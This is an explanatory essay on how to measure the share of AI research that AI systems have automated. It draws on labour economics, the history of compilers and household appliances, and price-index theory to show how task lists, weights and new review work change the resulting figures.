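# Measuring how much of AI research is automated, and the new work the measures miss

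## What does it mean to say that a share of AI research is automated?

AI research and development (AI R&D) is the work of creating and improving AI systems, including research on making them safe. The companies that build the most capable systems now give a growing share of that work to the systems themselves. In September 2026, Anthropic said that its AI model Claude "leads" 26% of the company's AI R&D, as Campbell reported in *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work* (2026). To interpret such a percentage, a reader needs to know what work the total includes and how much of a task AI must do for the task to count.

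Reports also disagree about what counts as AI research, the total from which the share is calculated. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) includes safety and security research. *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026), a report on an expert workshop held in July 2025, limits the term to work that makes AI more capable, though it also counts the design and manufacture of better chips. A company that automated its safety research more slowly than its other research would report a higher automated share if it left safety out.

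### The stages of the work

*Automation of AI R&D* (Owen, 2024), from Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, draws on hour-long interviews with eight researchers about their daily work. Some came from large AI companies and others from universities, open-source projects and a start-up. They described in concrete terms what they do at each stage.

A project starts with choosing an idea. For example, if a model scores 75% on a test and the team needs 80%, somebody has to decide what to change. The next step is to design the experiment. One participant described stating in advance how much a change should shift some measure of the system, so that the result would distinguish between two rival hypotheses.

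Then someone writes the code. One participant had spent at least a month programming variants of "sparse attention", a technique in which a language model compares each word of a text with only some of the others to save computation. New code usually fails at first, so this stage includes debugging. If a saved model does not load, for instance, the researcher tries loading it on a single machine and then adds the complications back one at a time.

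Running and monitoring experiments is a job of its own when the experiments are large. One participant kept a big spreadsheet to schedule planned training jobs. Another launched batches of experiments and made sure that faults in the computing cluster didn't stop any of them. Analysing results can mean going through a model's wrong answers and finding that most of the errors on one kind of question come from a single recurring mistake. The rest of the work is communicating and making decisions, such as answering a colleague who can't continue her project without a reply, or choosing which experiments get scarce computing power.

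These stages overlap, and one can contain others. When a bug appears halfway through the coding, for example, the researcher guesses at the cause and runs an experiment to check the guess. This makes it hard to assign hours to stages. Owen found it hard to say how long planning takes because it overlaps with designing experiments and reading other people's work.

### Agents, logs and degrees of automation

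An AI agent is a language model with tools and some form of working memory, so it can edit files, run programs and react to the results as well as answer questions. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, from June 2026, describes how the company adopted agents. Until 2023 its staff wrote code much as people at any technology company did. Then they began copying short snippets from chatbots into their editors. From 2025 agents wrote and edited whole files, and by mid-2026 they were running code and delegating hours of work to other agents.

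In one of Anthropic's examples of delegation, a routine upgrade had begun to crash tens of thousands of training jobs. An engineer asked Claude to investigate, giving it little more than some text and access to the cluster. Claude worked through the running jobs, changing one setting at a time, until it found an obscure debugging flag that triggered the crash. It then reproduced the crash and confirmed a fix. This took about two hours, compared with the two to three days of work Anthropic would normally have expected. The engineer supplied the goal and the access but not the method. In other cases the person also steers the agent along the way, and somebody has to judge whether the result is right. Review work is the time people spend specifying, steering, checking and correcting what AI produces.

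The agent also leaves a log of what it wrote, ran and changed. For the crashing jobs, the log would hold the settings Claude tried and the output of each test. Human researchers rarely leave such a complete record. Chan and colleagues count this as an advantage of AI labour because an auditor can check AI work more easily than equivalent human work. This advantage requires a person or another program to read the log.

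Researchers can delegate anywhere from very little to almost all of a task to AI. At the low end, a researcher occasionally asks a chatbot for the name of a function. Further up, she still writes the code but AI speeds up parts of it, and beyond that AI writes large pieces, which she directs closely and joins together. Next come AI-led tasks, which AI mostly completes from a broad request while a person supervises and approves. At the top, humans take almost no part. Epoch AI's *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026) includes a scale of this kind, from 0 to 5, with its list of tasks. The measured share of automated research depends heavily on which levels count as automated. For example, a count of AI-led tasks leaves out those in which AI does large pieces of the work under close direction, even if that help saves the researcher days.

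### Share, speed-up and acceleration

People who discuss automated research often confuse three quantities. The automated share is the fraction of the work, on a given list of tasks, that AI does or leads. The speed-up is the human time a piece of work takes without AI divided by the human time it takes with AI. Acceleration is how many times faster AI systems improve than they did in some reference period.

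A hypothetical project takes one researcher 40 hours: 20 on writing and debugging code, 8 on monitoring the runs, and 12 on everything else. An agent then takes over the writing and debugging, but she needs 20 hours to specify what she wants and check what it produces. If each task is weighted by the hours it used to take, the automated share has risen from zero to 50%. The project still takes her 40 hours, so there is no speed-up, and models don't improve any sooner.

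Suppose instead that she has no agent, only an assistant that explains error messages and suggests fixes while she leads every task herself. The project falls from 40 hours to 30, a speed-up of 1.33, but the count of AI-led tasks stays at zero. And if the company's chips are already busy around the clock, the ten hours she saves may not produce any result sooner.

Acceleration can also come from sources other than automation. The company might buy twice as many chips and train larger models while its researchers work exactly as before. Something similar may have happened in 2024. Epoch AI found that the best score on its index of AI capabilities began rising about 90% faster that April. The change roughly coincided with the rise of reasoning models, which work through a problem in steps before they answer, and with heavier use of reinforcement learning, in which developers train a model by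 rewarding successful attempts. The timing doesn't prove that these developments caused the acceleration, but they could explain it without any change in who does the research.

The three quantities affect one another, but less directly than the headlines suggest. If AI reduced the 20 hours of coding, including review, to zero, the other 20 hours would remain, so the project would go at most twice as fast. This is an example of Amdahl's law, a rule from computer science that the parts of a process that haven't been sped up limit how fast the whole can go. The value of the extra output also matters. Redwood Research, an AI safety research organisation, guessed that engineers would be less than twice as productive even if AI wrote 90% of the code, because AI makes it easy to produce a lot of code of very low value.

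Getting from faster staff to faster progress takes a further step. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, a post from April 2026 about one of Anthropic's models, gives a rough conversion. It starts from a stronger assumption than a speed-up on particular tasks, namely that AI help is worth as much as having every employee do everything, meetings and thinking included, *L* times faster. If *C* is the factor by which computing power for experiments grows, then

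pace of research progress = *L*^0.55 × *C*^0.45.

With *L* = 4 and no extra computing power, research goes about 2.15 times as fast. But the post attributes only about two thirds of AI progress to this sort of research. It attributes the other third to larger training runs, which don't grow when staff work faster. Overall progress is therefore ⅔ × 2.15 + ⅓, or about 1.75, times as fast as before. To double the pace of overall progress, staff would have to work about 5.3 times as fast.

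The exponents are guesses, and the answer is sensitive to them. Redwood Research also considers values of 0.3 and 0.7 for labour somewhat plausible. With those values, the same calculation gives between 1.3 and 2.1 times the progress for a fourfold gain.

So a company's automated share is a poor guide to its acceleration. In November 2026, two months after Anthropic published its 26% figure, the nonprofit evaluator METR estimated that the company was improving its models' ability to do well-specified tasks around twice as fast as a year earlier, and attributed much of the speedup to help from AI (Chan and Huamani, 2026, *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*). That speedup can't be calculated from the 26% with a simple formula.

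### Who wants the number

In 1964 the computer scientist I. J. Good argued that a machine smarter than people could design still better machines and so begin an "intelligence explosion". Forecasters who take this argument seriously want to know how close AI is to driving its own development. They have mostly extrapolated from things that are easier to measure, such as computing power or the length of the software tasks that AI can complete. Epoch AI proposes tracking the fraction of research tasks that AI has automated as a more direct signal.

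Toner and colleagues report that the workshop's participants fell into two camps, one expecting rapid progress to very advanced systems and the other expecting a plateau. A rising share of automated research may not settle the disagreement, because it fits both views. The first camp takes it to mean that AI will speed up the automation of the remaining tasks. The second can reply that AI has taken the tasks that are easiest to describe and grade, so quick progress on those only means that progress will stall sooner. Knowing which tasks the share contains would help more.

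The companies have a practical need to know whether human review keeps pace with what their agents produce. Some have also written thresholds for AI-driven research into their safety policies. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) judged it plausible that Anthropic's July models had already crossed an early warning threshold.

Governments have the least information of the three. They may have to decide what companies must report, or whether to require some minimum of human involvement in AI R&D. Yet they depend almost entirely on what the companies choose to release, and the workshop's participants thought a great acceleration could happen inside a company with few visible signs outside. Anthropic said it published *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* in September 2026 to give the public and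 governments better visibility.

### A job that changes during the measurement

The automated share of AI research would be easier to measure if researchers' work didn't change. In 2024 that work looked fairly stable. All eight participants Owen interviewed described engineering and debugging as important and time-consuming. Six stressed that planning and forming hypotheses were extremely important, but said these took little dedicated time. One estimated that an agent able to carry out well-defined experiments would automate 60% of their own working time. Nobody timed the work, so these are only impressions, but the participants agreed that engineering would be automated first.

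They disagreed about how soon automation would come. Two expected that within five years agents would write code and run experiments from plain-language descriptions. Two others expected little effect on research, and the remaining four expected better assistants but few fully automated tasks.

At Anthropic, at least, the two optimists' prediction came true well ahead of schedule. Agents have taken over much of the engineering that used to take up researchers' days. By May 2026 Claude was writing more than 80% of the code that the company merged into its codebase, up from low single digits before February 2025. Anthropic also reports that Claude can match or outperform skilled people at carrying out a well-specified experiment. In the second quarter of 2026 the typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024, though the company says this almost certainly overstates the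 gain in productivity.

Anthropic's engineers still have full days, but they now direct and review code they used to type. All four of Owen's participants who raised the reliability of AI had warned that someone would have to inspect its work, and that slow inspection could cancel the benefit. The workshop discussed a more general version, an "expanding pie" in which further progress keeps requiring new kinds of contribution from people. A reader commenting on the Redwood Research post objected that measures of share and of speed-up both ignore how having AI changes the work a company does.

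In the invented project, once the agent takes over the code, AI leads 20 of the 40 hours on the original list, or half. But the researcher now spends 20 hours on specifying and checking, which the list omits because those tasks did not exist when someone drew it up. Adding them brings the total to 60 hours and lowers AI's share to a third, even though the agent does the same coding.

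## How does automation take work out of a job and put new work in?

Labour economists treat a job as a bundle of tasks. A machine rarely takes over all of them at once, so a job can survive the automation of most of its original tasks. It can also gain tasks that nobody did before. Economists have seen this in factories, offices and telephone exchanges, and a researcher who hands her coding to an agent and then spends the time on checking is in a similar position.

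### Displacement and reinstatement

*Automation and New Tasks* (Acemoglu and Restrepo, 2019) describes two opposing forces. Automation takes tasks away from people, while new tasks in which people have an advantage over machines give them work again.

Their model starts from the range of tasks needed to make something. Imagine these tasks in a line, with those best suited to machines at one end and those best suited to people at the other. The line has a fixed length of 1. It ends at *N*, the newest task, and so begins at *N* − 1. Machines do every task below some point *I*, and people do the rest. In the simplest case, where every task takes the same share of spending, the share of income that goes to workers is

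labour's share = *N* − *I*.

Automation raises *I*, and new tasks raise *N*. Suppose people do the top 60% of the line, and machines then take over another tenth of the line, so labour's share falls to 50%. If new tasks amounting to a tenth of the line later appear at the top, they replace the same amount of already mechanised work at the bottom, and labour's share returns to 60%.

If a task list is never revised, *N* stays fixed. The automated share based on that list rises with every advance in automation and never falls when new work appears. In the example, the share would be 50%, although machines do only 40% of the current work.

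Displacement can be fast. Between 1920 and 1940 AT&T, the US telephone monopoly, introduced mechanical switching city by city. *What Makes New Work Different from More Work?* (Autor, Chin and colleagues, 2026) cites research showing that the number of operators in a city fell by 50 to 80% within a decade of the change. Yet the variety of paid work has grown as farming, textiles and mining have shed workers. Displacement alone would have pushed people into an ever narrower set of activities, which is partly why economists added new tasks to the model.

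The two forces needn't balance. Acemoglu and Restrepo attribute slower employment growth in recent decades to faster displacement, especially in manufacturing, and to weaker reinstatement and slower productivity growth. But they infer this from industry-level data and don't observe the tasks themselves.

### New job titles in the census

*New Frontiers* (Autor, Chin and colleagues, 2024) looked for new work more directly, in US census records. People describe their jobs on the census in their own words, and coders sort the answers into standard categories using an index of tens of thousands of job titles. The Census Bureau updates this index every decade. When coders repeatedly find a title that matches no entry, managers decide whether it is distinct and common enough to add.

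Autor and colleagues compared successive editions of this index from 1940 to 2018. They matched similar phrases with software and then checked extensively by hand, because the Bureau doesn't mark its additions and often rewords old titles. They excluded new names for existing work, such as "software applications developer", which was already in the index as "software developer".

The titles that survived include airplane designer (added to the index in 1950), artificial intelligence specialist (2000) and cybersecurity analyst (2018). Many others have little to do with technology, such as tattooer (1950), sommelier (2010) and drama therapist (2018).

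By this method, roughly 60% of Americans employed in 2018 worked under titles added since 1940. The figure was 74% for professionals and 46% for production workers. Up to 1980, much of the new work was in middle-paid factory and clerical occupations. After that, it was mostly in highly paid professions and, to a lesser extent, low-paid services.

The 60% is an estimate, since the Bureau doesn't record how many people hold each title. Autor and colleagues assumed that workers are spread evenly across the titles within an occupation. If 10 of an occupation's 200 titles are new, they count 5% of its workers as doing new work. This is a strong assumption, because a new title may have few holders for years and some never catch on. They checked it against the 1940 census, for which people's original answers survive. Occupations with a larger share of new titles had more people in new work, but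 the relationship was weaker than one for one.

The index also lags behind the work. Orville and Wilbur Wright gave their occupations as "Merchant, bicycle" in the 1900 census and "Inventor, aeroplane" in the next, but airplane designer entered the index four decades later. Job titles are also too broad to show changes in tasks. An AI researcher who now spends half her day reviewing agents' code would still write "AI researcher" on the form, so the census would show no change. The 60% therefore gives only a rough idea of how much the tasks within a job can change in a lifetime.

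The source of the new job titles matters more for forecasting. Autor and colleagues compared the text of US patents with two descriptions of each occupation, one of the tasks its workers perform and one of what it produces. They classed a patent as automation if it resembled the tasks, as an automatic mail-processing machine resembles a mail handler's duties. A patent that resembled the occupation's output counted as augmentation, because it might improve or extend that output and so create demand for new expertise. For example, they classed a patent on strengthening fingernails as augmentation for nail technicians. A single patent could fall into both classes or neither.

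New job titles appeared in occupations where augmentation patents were common. Automation patents did not predict new titles, even though both kinds of patent tend to cluster in the same occupations. The pattern held when the team tested for cause and effect by using breakthrough inventions from two decades earlier to isolate changes in the later flow of patents. Demand also mattered, as fewer new titles emerged in occupations that lost business to Chinese imports. So automation alone does not bring about reinstatement, which seems to depend on new products and services and on customers who want them.

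### Redefinition, relocation and creation

Anyone who counts automated tasks can miss work in three ways. One is redefinition, in which people stop thinking of the automated part of a job as part of the job. Adding up columns of figures once filled much of an accountant's day, but few accountants would now list it as a task. If an evaluator builds a task list by asking today's accountants what they do, the list will omit the adding, and the automated share will look smaller than it would on a list from before the calculator.

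Relocation means the work moves to people the measure doesn't count, such as another team, a contractor or a group that monitors the machines. If a company tracks only its researchers' hours while a separate group checks the agents' work, it will overestimate the time saved because it leaves out the hours it pays that group to work.

Creation adds tasks that no earlier list contains, like the specifying and checking in the invented project.

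Most real changes mix the three, but programming comes close to pure redefinition.

### Compilers and "automatic programming"

In 1985 the computer scientist David Parnas resigned from a panel that advised the US government on software for missile defence. Several people had suggested that most of the software could be written automatically. In one of the essays he sent with his resignation, published in *Software Aspects of Strategic Defense Systems* (Parnas, 1985), he wrote that he had heard such claims throughout his career.

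The oldest paper on automatic programming that Parnas knew of dated from the 1940s, when programmers fed their programs into computers on paper tape. They punched the tape themselves and read the holes by eye, and Parnas had seen some of them correct a program by patching the tape. In the paper, Saul Gorn of the Aberdeen Proving Ground concluded that automatic programming was feasible. By automatic programming, he meant what programmers now call an assembler. The programmer would write a short code such as CLA, and the computer would punch the right holes.

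After assemblers arrived, people in the 1950s began using "automatic programming" to refer to compilers, which translate a language such as FORTRAN into the computer's own instructions. Programmers no longer had to write those instructions, but they still had to work out a method and express it in FORTRAN, and that work came to be called "programming". Parnas concluded that automatic programming had always been "a euphemism for programming with a higher-level language than was then available". A University of Texas course page, *Automatic Programming*, likewise explains that "automatic" has meant more automatic than current practice.

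How much of programming has been automated depends on which year's idea of programming is used. By the standards of the 1940s, almost all of it has been, since hardly anyone now punches holes or picks machine instructions by hand. Yet it would be odd to say that the work of programmers in 1985 was nearly all automated, because they had full-time jobs doing the part that was left.

Despite the redefinition, Parnas credited compilers with a very large gain in productivity, and with more reliable programs, since programmers had fewer details to get wrong. He noticed that the meaning of "artificial intelligence" had shifted in a similar way. He wrote that people in the Middle Ages thought arithmetic required intelligence, and that once we understand how a program solves a problem, we stop thinking of it as AI.

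He also explained why so much work remained. If the input to an automatic system describes a method step by step, writing that input is itself programming. If it describes only the desired result, people make mistakes in the description just as they do in programs. And they often can't decide what they want until they have tried a version of the system.

Parnas thought that systems working only from a description of the result would produce hopelessly inefficient programs and were unlikely to become practical for demanding uses such as missile defence. AI agents have since made much of that scepticism out of date, which limits how far the comparison with compilers applies. A compiler leaves the choice of method to the programmer, but Claude found the method itself when the Anthropic engineer with the crashing training jobs gave it a goal and access to the cluster. If "research" comes to mean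 only the work AI leaves to people, as "programming" came to mean the work FORTRAN left, people may have much less left to do than programmers did. But somebody still has to check an agent's work, whereas programmers seldom need to read the instructions a compiler produces.

### Household appliances

American women went on spending many hours on housework after machines entered the home. The historian Ruth Schwartz Cowan examines why in *More Work for Mother*. According to the University of Pennsylvania's description of the book, the new devices mainly replaced work that men, children and servants had done.

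Cowan reports in a magazine article, Invention & Technology's *Less Work For Mother?*, that the earliest time studies, from the first three decades of the twentieth century, found that the average American housewife did 50 to 60 hours of unpaid work a week. Half a century later, with an electric or gas range, a washing machine, a vacuum cleaner and a refrigerator, she still did 50 to 60 hours. Women who also had full-time jobs did about 35.

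Laundry is the clearest example. Women spent an average of 5.8 hours a week on it in 1925 and 6.2 hours in 1964, while the amount of washing grew. Men gave up detachable collars and cuffs, so the whole shirt had to be washed. Housewives began to change both sheets every week instead of moving the top one to the bottom, and teenagers began to change their underwear daily. By the 1980s the average housewife was washing about ten times as much laundry by weight as her mother had. The dates of these figures don't match well enough to calculate the gain in output per hour, but it was clearly large, and people used it to have cleaner clothes instead of spending less time on laundry.

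This extra washing is an old task done far more often, not a new task in the sense used so far. A task list would include laundry in both 1925 and 1964, with nearly the same hours beside it, so a reader couldn't tell from the list that the machine had changed anything.

Part of the time went on work that had moved into the home. Before the electric washer, many households had employed a laundress or sent their washing to a commercial laundry, and the machine put both out of business. The vacuum cleaner came in as domestic servants were becoming scarcer. Between 1910 and 1920 their number fell from about 1.85 million to 1.41 million, while the number of households rose from 20.3 million to 24.4 million. In better-off homes, the *Invention & Technology* article explains, the housewife "Mrs. Smith" now did with a vacuum cleaner what the servant "Maggie" had once done with a broom. Daminger,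 in *Housewives rescued from washing-day drudgery*, quotes Cowan's judgement that a housewife of 1950 could produce alone what her counterpart of 1850 had needed a staff of three or four to produce. A count of the housewife's own hours would leave out the staff's hours, so it would show no saving even though the household as a whole was using much less labour.

Housewives also acquired tasks that had not existed before. *The "Industrial Revolution" in the Home* (Cowan, 1976) describes how housewives in the 1920s no longer had to haul water or keep the kitchen fire going, but had to keep the new indoor bathroom spotless. The car had a larger effect. As more women learned to drive, grocers, bakers and doctors stopped coming to the house, and housewives took on the driving, including trips such as taking a child to hockey practice that no list of household tasks in 1900 would have included.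 A time-use expert quoted in the article estimated that by 1974 housewives spent about one full working day a week on the road and in shops, compared with less than two hours in the 1920s.

The economist Valerie Ramey later checked the hours against nearly every time-use study from 1912 onwards. *Trends in Time Use in Twentieth Century America* (Ramey, 2010) confirms that housewives' hours fell by only a few a week between 1900 and 1965. Among all women aged roughly 25 to 54, including those with jobs, weekly hours fell by six up to 1965 and by another twelve by 2005. Men's weekly hours rose by 13 over the century, according to *Time Spent in Home Production in the Twentieth-Century United States* (Ramey, 2009). Most of the fall in women's hours after 1965 came by 1975, after the main wave of appliances had spread, so it is hard to attribute it to the machines.

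After the mid-1970s the total stopped falling, but time spent on cooking and laundry continued to decline while time spent on children grew. Ramey suspects that competition for university places explains part of the increase, because college-educated parents in Canada, where admission is less competitive, showed no such rise. If she is right, parents spent the freed hours on something they had come to value more and that had little to do with appliances.

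Cowan's case shows that hours worked are a poor measure of what a machine has done, though it doesn't show that saved time always disappears. The same pattern could appear at an AI company if each experiment took less of its researchers' time, but they ran many more experiments and worked as long as ever.

### What if AI can do the new tasks too?

In all these cases people took on the new work because no machine could do it. A compiler couldn't decide what a program was for, and a washing machine couldn't drive. AI may be different, because if it can learn any task, it can learn the new ones too. There would then be no guarantee that new work will go to people, or that enough of it will appear. The economist Daniel Susskind uses the term task encroachment for the possibility that machines take over an ever larger set of tasks until labour's share of income approaches zero. In the model above,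 *I* would catch up with *N*.

Restrepo, who helped to build that model and has sat on Anthropic's Economic Advisory Council since May 2025, has worked through the extreme case. Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, assumes that computers can do every kind of valuable work if they have enough computing power, and that computing power grows without limit. The amount of any one kind of work that gets done is then

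work done = human labour + computing power ÷ *α*,

where *α* is the computing power it takes to replace one unit of human labour in that work.

He separates bottleneck work, which has to expand if the economy is to keep growing, from supplementary work, which doesn't. Producing energy and advancing science are plausible bottlenecks, while hospitality and the arts may be supplementary. His main result is that computers end up doing all the bottleneck work, alone or alongside people, but some supplementary work may stay entirely with people.

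Restrepo explains why comparative advantage does not prevent this. The usual argument is that even if AI is better at everything, it should specialise in what it does best and leave the rest to people. But suppose AI does half of the bottleneck tasks and people do the other half. As computing power grows, AI's half expands while the human half stays about the same size, because the number of people is limited. The human half soon limits total output, so it becomes worthwhile to move some of the computing power into it.

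People would still earn wages in this economy, because computing power would still be scarce and a person who does a task frees some of it for other uses. But a worker's wage would be no higher than the value of the computing power her work saves. As total computing power grows, labour's share of income would fall towards zero. Restrepo extends the argument to science. Assuming for simplicity that all scientific work is a bottleneck, he finds that the pace of discovery comes to depend on computing power instead of the number of scientists.

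The economists base their reply on what new work has required in the past. In their 2026 paper, Autor and colleagues argue that new work pays more because it requires expertise that is necessary and scarce. They matched people's descriptions of their own jobs, from the 1940 and 1950 censuses and from surveys between 2011 and 2023, to the index of titles, so they could identify the individuals in new work instead of estimating their number. These people were younger, better educated and better paid than others in the same detailed occupation and industry. The pay premium was highest for the newest titles and shrank as knowledge of the work spread. On this view, people keep finding work because each new activity requires expertise that few yet have, and some people acquire it.

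That is good evidence about how people have come to hold new jobs, but it comes from a period when machines couldn't also acquire the know-how. The reply works as long as people learn new kinds of work sooner or more cheaply than AI does. The historical record isn't entirely reassuring either. Autor and colleagues note that labour's share of US income has fallen by about 6 percentage points since the early 2000s, roughly a tenth of its earlier level.

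Restrepo's result describes a distant limit, and he gives no date for reaching it. He also distinguishes between work that AI can do and work that it is worth using AI for. A company whose chips are fully occupied might keep people on a task that AI could handle, because the computing power is worth more in an experiment. Over the next few years, people at AI companies will more likely take up new tasks and then hand some of them to AI, perhaps quite soon after.

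An old task list also omits new tasks that AI does from the start. Autor and colleagues thought it quite plausible that automation creates new work for machines, but they could not measure it in the census. In AI research, an agent might run a hundred small experiments overnight that no researcher would have thought worth her time. If an evaluator added those experiments to the list, AI's share would go up.

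## How does the answer depend on the task list and the weights?

To measure how much of AI R&D is automated, someone must first divide the work into tasks and decide how much weight to give each one. In June 2026, Epoch AI drew on earlier literature and brainstorming to list more than sixty tasks at a leading AI company, and asked readers to point out mistakes and gaps. It grouped the tasks into six categories, which appear in Envisioning's *O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026) as Decide, Design, Build, Run, Analyze and Communicate. The Run category, for example, covers monitoring training runs and tests, keeping large computing clusters working, and keeping the models that customers use available.

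The staff then rated how far current AI automates each task on the 0-to-5 scale. A rating of 0 means AI adds nothing to the task, and a 3 means it does large pieces of the task under close direction. Tasks rated 4 or higher count as AI-led. Epoch AI calls the staff's ratings quite subjective.

Economists who study automation usually start from O\*NET, a US government database that breaks about 1,000 jobs into tasks. Epoch AI found it too coarse. The closest match for a researcher at an AI company is "Computer and Information Research Scientists", which has 15 tasks. The first is "Analyze problems to develop solutions involving computer hardware and software", which describes almost everything an AI engineer does. Her coding and planning would both fall under this task, even if an agent did all of the coding and none of the planning.

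A coarse task list can also inflate estimates of the time AI saves. Anthropic estimated that its current models could raise US labour productivity by 1.8% a year over ten years. In METR's (2026) reconstruction of the calculation, people regularly use the Claude chatbot for about 11% of O\*NET tasks, weighted by wages, and the work they bring to it takes 80% less time. This implies a total gain of about 17%. METR objects that a single O\*NET task covers many smaller ones. A translator may finish one paragraph five times faster with Claude, but she probably brings it the paragraphs where it helps most, so the same saving may not apply to the rest of her translating.

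Finer task lists can also distort the result. Epoch AI split a task whenever it thought AI would automate the parts at very different times. It split tasks that require research judgement especially finely, because people disagree about them. If an evaluator reports the percentage of tasks that AI leads, every entry counts the same, so each extra entry for work that AI doesn't yet lead lowers the percentage.

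Epoch AI itself warns that new tasks may appear and that some present ones may become pointless. Researchers write memos to summarise what they have learned, but AI systems may have other ways of passing results to one another. Future systems might even make progress in ways that look nothing like today's research, and a list based on human workflows would then include none of that work.

### A project of 100 hours

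An invented project shows how much the result can depend on the task list and the weights. Before AI, the project takes 100 hours of human work. Agents then take over the coding and the running of experiments, and people take on new work specifying and checking what the agents do. Later the team adds an AI log reader, which picks out the parts of the agents' logs that a person should look at.

| Human hours | Before AI | With agents | With agents and log reader |
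|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | 50 | 5 | 5 |
| Running and debugging | 20 | 5 | 5 |
| Analysis | 15 | 10 | 10 |
| Planning | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Writing up | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Specifying tasks for agents | – | 5 | 5 |
| Reading agent logs | – | 15 | 5 |
| Checking results | – | 10 | 10 |
| Redoing failures | – | 5 | 5 |
| **Total** | **100** | **70** | **60** |

With agents, the five original tasks take 35 hours instead of 100. The new tasks take another 35, so the whole project takes 70.

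AI leads coding and running, which used to take 70 of the 100 hours, so the automated share is 70% under pre-AI weights. Current weights count each task by the human hours it takes now. Under these weights, coding and running make up only 10 of 70 hours, or 14%. Even without the new tasks, the share would be 10 of 35 hours, or 29%, because people now spend so little time on the work AI has taken over. If every task counted equally, the share would be 40% on the original list and 22% on the longer one.

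An evaluator who asked only how long the original tasks now take would report a speed-up of 100 ÷ 35, or 2.9. Counting everything people do gives 100 ÷ 70, or 1.43. In general,

speed-up = 1 ÷ (1 − *s* + *r*),

where *s* is the old hours removed and *r* is the new hours added, both as fractions of the old total. Here *s* is 0.65 and *r* is 0.35. Each hour of new work cancels an hour saved, so there is no speed-up if *r* equals *s*, as in the earlier 40-hour project, where review took as long as the coding had. If *r* is larger than *s*, the project takes longer than it did before AI.

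New work lowers the speed-up most when AI saves a lot of time. Adding 10 hours of it would cut the speed-up here from 2.9 to 2.2. On a project where AI saved no time, the same 10 hours would cut it only from 1 to 0.91.

The log reader then cuts log reading from 15 hours to 5. The project now takes 60 hours, and the speed-up rises to 1.67. AI now leads log reading too, so the share under current weights rises to 15 hours out of 60, or 25%. The original list has no line for log reading, so its share stays at 70% and its speed-up at 2.9. The fixed list overstated the saving when the agents arrived and then missed a later advance in automation.

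Current weights can mislead as well. Suppose the log reader were so good that nobody had to read logs. The project would take 55 hours and the speed-up would rise to 1.82, but the automated share would fall to 18% (10 of the 55 hours). This happens because a task that AI does with no human help takes no human hours, so it drops out of the count. If AI did all its tasks unaided, the share under current weights would be zero.

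The 14% also depends on treating review as separate work. On Epoch AI's scale, a task rated 4 already includes a person supervising, correcting and approving the AI's work. An evaluator could therefore reasonably count all 35 hours of new work under coding and running, because those tasks created it. The AI-led tasks would then take 45 of the 70 hours, or 64%, even though the work itself is the same. As METR notes, economics has no standard way of dividing time into tasks. The speed-up, however, stays at 1.43 wherever the evaluator puts the review hours, as long as she counts them.

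### Why new tasks have no earlier weight

Pre-AI weights can't simply be extended to the new tasks. Reading agent logs, for example, has a weight of zero because nobody did it before there were agents. Nor can an evaluator set the weight by estimating how long the task would have taken without AI, because without agents there would have been no logs to read.

For new tasks that produce something useful, the question has an answer, but the answer can mislead. In *Formal Uplift*, Cunningham and Whitfill (2026) mention that one of them began building apps for his own use once Claude could produce a working one from a single request. Building an app by hand would have taken him months. If he counted those months, he would seem to have become enormously more productive. But he had built almost no apps before, which suggests that they weren't worth much to him. Cunningham and Whitfill call such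 work a "Cadillac task" and show that it can inflate a measure of productivity without limit.

Cunningham (2026), in *LLM Time-Saving and Demand Theory*, compares the problem to a technology that turns lead into gold and cuts the price of gold by 99%. A household that never bought gold gains nothing if the gain is measured by what it used to buy. Suppose it now spends 1% of its income on gold. That gold would have cost its whole income at the old price, so the household seems to be twice as rich when the gain is measured by what it buys now.

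Statisticians who measure inflation face this difficulty too. A price index compares the cost of a basket of goods at two dates, and statisticians can base the basket on what people bought at the earlier date (a Laspeyres index) or the later one (a Paasche index).

METR applies the same idea to working time. An engineer spends an eight-hour day writing four documents and four pull requests (proposed changes to code), each of which takes an hour. AI then halves the time for a pull request, and she writes eight of them a day along with her four documents. With AI, her old day's work would take six hours, a speed-up of 1.33. Without AI, her new day's work would take twelve hours, a speed-up of 1.5. The gain in the value of her work lies between these two figures. If value is the square root of documents times pull requests, for example, it rises by a factor of 1.41.

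The range widens quickly as AI improves. If a pull request used to take five hours and now takes one, the speed-up is 1.67 when calculated from the old mix of work and 3 when calculated from the present mix. The true gain lies in the range only if people divide their time well and know how much AI helps them with each task. METR notes that in practice people act on their beliefs about AI, and sometimes use it mainly to learn how to use it.

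The speed-up of 2.9 for the 100-hour project is based on the old tasks and is too high, although by this reasoning it should be too low. It is too high because it leaves out the 35 hours of review. METR's comparison counts everything a person must do to complete a task as part of the time the task takes with AI. When the review hours are added back to coding and running, the old list gives a speed-up of 1.43.

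Real estimates based on the present mix of tasks can be large. In February, METR (2026) used a language model to estimate how long an experienced engineer without AI would have taken to do the tasks in 5,305 agent logs from seven of its technical staff. The estimated time savings ranged from about 1.5 to 13 times. METR treats them as a soft upper bound on the true gain, which is sensible because the list contains only work that people had chosen to give to an agent.

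### Updating the weights

Statistical offices update their baskets to keep them current. The Bureau of Labor Statistics has given the main US consumer price index new weights every year since 2023, according to its *Frequently Asked Questions about the Chained Consumer Price Index*. The weights are based on spending two years earlier and stay fixed for twelve months. A companion index uses each month's actual spending and links, or chains, the monthly changes together, so it can reflect shoppers switching from pork to beef when pork becomes more expensive.

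From 2001 to 2023 the two indexes differed by about 0.2 percentage points a year on average. Household spending evidently changes slowly enough that old weights cause little error. In the 100-hour project, by contrast, coding falls from 50% of human time to 7% in a single step.

Even frequent updates don't fully solve the problem of new goods. The IMF's *Commodity Substitution, Sample Space and New Goods*, a chapter in a manual on import and export prices, explains that a new good can enter a chained index once it has prices for two successive periods. The index therefore misses the good's effect in the period when it arrives.

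A chained measure of the invented project would have the same gap. The first link covers only the five original tasks, because only those exist both before AI and with agents, and it gives a speed-up of 2.86. The second link covers all nine tasks, which exist both before and after the log reader, and it gives 70 ÷ 60, or 1.17. Multiplying the links gives 3.33, twice the true speed-up of 1.67. The chain includes the effect of the log reader but leaves out the 35 hours of review that arrived with the agents. Later links can't correct the error, because each one covers only changes made after the review was added.

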